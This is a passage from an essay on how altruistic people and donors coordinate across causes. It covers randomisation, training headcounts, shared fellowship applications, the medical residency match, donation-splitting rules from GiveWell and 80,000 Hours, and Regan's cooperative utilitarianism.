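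Tossing coins also ignores talent, so some of the people best suited to A will go to B. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) discusses a similar problem about a lawn. In a year there are 1,000 occasions when somebody would benefit from walking across it, but the ideal number of crossings is 100. People could each cross with a 10% chance. Regan thinks they could also each estimate how many others have more to gain from crossing, and cross only if that number is below 100.

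Newcomers could similarly join A only if they think they are among the 300 people best suited to it. But far more than 300 would probably think so, a problem that tossing a coin avoids. Players in Camerer and Lovallo's entry game overrated themselves in much the same way.

People also have little reason to follow the coin flip. If everyone else randomises correctly, a newcomer can expect to do about as much good by ignoring the coin and joining A out of preference. If many people do that, A becomes overcrowded again.

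### Taking turns and counting the people in training

People who choose one at a time and can see accurate headcounts don't need to randomize their choices to spread across causes. In practice, they rely on periodic counts, and the overshoot can be as large as the number of people who commit between counts. If ten people a week commit to a cause, an annual count could miss as many as 520 people, and a monthly count about 43.

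Where training takes years, the count should include people still in training, since leaving them out led 225 people to train for 100 posts in the earlier example. It should also show how many trainees finish. If a fifth of trainees drop out or go elsewhere, filling 100 posts takes 125 trainees, and stopping at 100 would leave 20 posts empty. Enrolments are a better guide than stated intentions, since players in the market-entry games often broke non-binding promises.

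Frequent updates on how much support a cause has can encourage people to wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) explains why GiveWell avoided posting too many updates on how much its top charities had raised. If each gift led another donor to give less, everyone would want to give last. GiveWell planned to announce a charity's progress only when the charity seemed sure to raise as much as it could use well. A cause with a firm capacity limit could do the same, but people already in training would hear too late, as in the cobweb model.

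### Shared applications and referrals

If 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships and take three hours per application, they spend 15,000 hours in total. A single shared application would save 12,000 of those hours. If one team also did the first screening for all five fellowships, at ten minutes an application, screening would take about 167 staff hours instead of 833.

Fellowships could share forms and test results but decide separately whom to interview, which is safer than sharing the screening decision too. Suppose a first screen wrongly rejects half of the applicants who would do excellent work. Such an applicant has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five independent screens, compared with 50% if all five fellowships rely on the same screen. Wrongly rejecting good applicants is a serious risk, since MATS's coding test had almost no relationship with how well its fellows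 later did.

Referrals would help people who narrowly miss a place or apply to the wrong programme. AI safety programmes usually advise them to apply again, and nearly half of rejection letters mention the same course provider, BlueDot, which most applicants for advanced fellowships probably already know. Some programmes do more. For example, ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter and encourages overqualified applicants to come back as teachers.

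A referral works only if the second programme trusts the first one's judgement and has room. If the second programme is full, anyone it accepts displaces someone else. Referrals therefore do the most good when they send people to a less crowded cause or to the kinds of roles that organisations struggle to fill.

### Central matching

American hospitals have used a central match for new doctors since 1952. In the 1940s they competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about which specialities would suit the student. Applicants and hospitals still interview each other, but now each side submits a ranking of the other and a computer assigns the places. The method is closely related to one that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

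Suppose a technical fellowship and a policy fellowship have one place each. Kim and Lee prefer the technical fellowship, and Mo prefers the policy fellowship. The technical fellowship ranks Lee first, then Kim, then Mo. The policy fellowship ranks Kim first, then Mo, then Lee.

The computer starts with everyone's first choice, so Lee provisionally gets the technical place and Mo the policy place. It then tries Kim's second choice, the policy fellowship, which prefers Kim to Mo and gives Kim the place. Mo's second choice is the technical fellowship, but it prefers Lee, so Lee keeps that place and Mo ends up without one. Economists call this result stable because no applicant and fellowship could both do better by making a private deal with each other.

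The economist Alvin Roth found good evidence that stability matters by studying the matching schemes that several British regions set up for new doctors in the 1960s. The schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff produced stable matches and lasted. Most of the unstable schemes, including those in Newcastle and Birmingham, collapsed. Two unstable schemes survived, but each served a single medical school, where social pressure may have kept people from making private deals.

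Matching would help fellowships that lose time, or end up with empty places, because one strong applicant holds several offers. It can't create places, and thousands of doctors go without one in the American match each year, even though some hospitals have places left over. Matching theory also shows that a hospital with an empty place in one stable match will have one in every other stable match of the same rankings. Changing the matching method won't attract people to an option they didn't list.

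For the same reason, a match among AI safety fellowships alone would do little about crowding in AI safety, but one that also covered other causes could do more. Someone who listed an AI fellowship first and a biosecurity fellowship second would learn the outcome of both on the same day, instead of spending another year applying for the first. A match would suit fellowships that start at the same time each year better than ordinary jobs, which open whenever somebody leaves or an organisation grows.

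### Splitting donations

Money is easier to spread than people because donors can divide it. Effective Altruism Concepts, a guide to the movement's ideas, gives the example of two donors with $10,000 each who like the same two charities. Each charity can use only $10,000 well this year. If both donors pick a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that they pick the same one and half their money does little good. If each donor gives $5,000 to each charity, both charities get the $10,000 they can use, and the donors don't have to talk to each other.

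Waiting to see what other donors do can make things worse. Suppose two donors have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each gives to their second choice, hoping the other will fund the favourite, so the favourite gets nothing. Charities also lose time to fundraising while donors wait. 80,000 Hours adds that if donors want to fill only the funding gap that others leave, charities have a reason to exaggerate their needs and keep their reserves low.

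80,000 Hours suggests two rules for donors who share aims. One is the fair-share approach, in which donors divide a funding gap in proportion to how much each gives in a year. If a charity needs $90,000, a donor who gives $200,000 a year would pay $60,000 and one who gives $100,000 would pay $30,000. This works only if the donors know about each other and roughly agree on what the charity needs.

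The threshold approach needs less discussion among donors. They agree on how good a charity must be to deserve funding, and anyone who finds one above that standard gives to it until its funding gap closes or they have covered half of it. Each donor can then specialise, since they only have to compare a charity with the standard. But if three donors find the same charity in the same week and each covers half the gap, it gets 50% more than it needs.

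Donors who disagree can sometimes compromise. In 2014 GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could use at most $6.3 million well. A donor who planned to give it $1 million put the figure at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended less money from others, and SCI would still have received about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They settled on a target of $6.8 million, so the gift raised the total by half its value and the donor wasn't punished for disclosing it.

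In 2015 GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures cover half of its top charities' funding gaps and leave the rest to other donors. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali said that splitting was defensible, though not a common economic strategy. Splitting didn't require GiveWell to talk to every donor, and it gave small donors no reason to hold back. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, objects that splitting makes sense only if one is very pessimistic about how well effective altruists can cooperate, and that Good Ventures' fair share was substantially more than half.

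Splitting can also leave small donors with less influence than it seems to. Suppose a large donor fills half of whatever gap remains each year, and unmet needs carry over. A small donor's $100 makes the next year's gap $100 smaller, so the large donor gives $50 less that year, $25 less the year after, and $12.50 less the year after that. After those three years, the charity has only $12.50 more than it would have had without the gift. The large donor can spend the other $87.50 elsewhere, so it isn't wasted, but the small donor doesn't choose where it goes.

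### One funder as coordinator

Donors can avoid most of these problems by paying into a pooled fund and letting a manager decide where the money goes. Two donors to the same fund can't accidentally fill the same gap, and the manager can look at all the requests together. A large funder can do this on a bigger scale. It can also pay for supervisors where a field lacks them, or hire sixty people at once for a young cause that needs a critical mass.

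The danger is that the funder's mistakes become everyone's. Suppose only one of two causes will do any good, and the good done is proportional to the square root of the money it receives. A large funder that can identify the right cause 80% of the time does better on average than a smaller one that can do so 70% of the time. But ten smaller funders with equal budgets can do better than the large one if they judge independently:

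| Who decides | Average share of the possible good |
|---|---|
| One large funder, right 80% of the time, backs one cause | 80% |
| The same funder puts 94% into its favourite and 6% into the other | 82% |
| Ten independent funders, each right 70% of the time | 83% |
| Ten funders who all follow one adviser, right 70% of the time | 70% |

The ten independent funders do well because they are extremely unlikely to all pick the wrong cause, whereas the large funder picks it one time in five. The large funder can make up most of the difference by spending a little on the cause it thinks is worse. Ten funders who all take the same advice gain nothing from being separate.

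The independent funders come out ahead partly because of the assumption of square-root returns, which favour spreading out. If returns were constant, the large funder would do better, at 80% compared with 70%. Even so, 80,000 Hours thinks effective altruism depends too heavily on Coefficient Giving and would benefit from more diverse funding. It would also welcome other providers of career advice. Both changes would be somewhat less efficient, since several funders may study the same charity, but they would make it less likely that everybody makes the same mistake.

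### When everyone does their best and the group still fails

Suppose Ana is a charity's engineer and Ben runs its operations, and together they do 10 units of good. If only one of them switches, the charity has two people for one job and nobody for the other, and the total falls. So each is doing the best they can given what the other does, even though they would do 13 units if they swapped jobs.

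Regan examines the problem with two people called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the result is worth 6. Either of them would have reduced it to 0 by pushing alone, so both have obeyed act utilitarianism, the theory that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. But if both had pushed, the result would have been worth 10. Even an agreement to push doesn't remove the problem, because each should keep it only if the other will. If both break it, each has still done the best act available.

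This can happen when a cause needs a critical mass or when people suit different jobs, but the theory of congestion games showed that it can't happen when identical people divide themselves between causes with diminishing returns.

One option is for people to weigh the probability that their own action will make a difference. In a talk on individual and collective action, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Buying one chicken usually makes no difference, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an average of one death per purchase. Greaves concludes that someone who thinks about expected value can see the point of joining a large effort, and that people should still consider coordinating with others.

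Expected value reasoning doesn't solve Whiff and Poof's problem, though. Whiff should push only if the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5%. If each thinks the other has a 30% chance of pushing, neither will. In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects to treating other people's choices as background facts in this way, because other moral people are also asking what they should do, and the right answer for them partly determines the situation everyone faces. In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) argues that a theory of what each person should do leaves out what people should do as a group.

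Under Regan's solution, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should first identify everyone else who is willing and able to cooperate. They should then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both cooperators and recognise each other, they both push. If Poof isn't a cooperator and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either.

Regan proves that people who follow the theory correctly always achieve the best result open to them as a group, however many or few they are. The proof leaves out the time and effort of following the theory, which could occasionally outweigh the benefit. He also proves that no theory can guarantee this result unless it sets requirements for how people decide as well as for which act they perform.

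Critics may say that the theory offers little guidance when others don't cooperate. It does give an answer in the two-cause model, if the cooperators know how many of the 400 newcomers will join A regardless:

| Newcomers who will join A regardless | Cooperators | Cooperators who should join A | Cooperators who should join B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
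| 399 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the only cooperator predicts what everyone else will do and responds to it, as act utilitarianism already required. The objection is therefore right that the theory adds nothing for someone who has nobody to cooperate with. In the first two rows, the theory doesn't say which 100 cooperators should join B. Regan suggests that people look for a difference between them that everyone can recognise, settle for a slightly worse plan that is easier to agree on, or choose at random.

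The hardest part is identifying the other cooperators. Suppose all 400 newcomers are willing to cooperate, but each believes that only 100 are and that the other 300 will join A regardless. All 400 will then join B to balance the 300 they expect in A, and the group will do much worse than if everyone had followed the headcounts and joined A.
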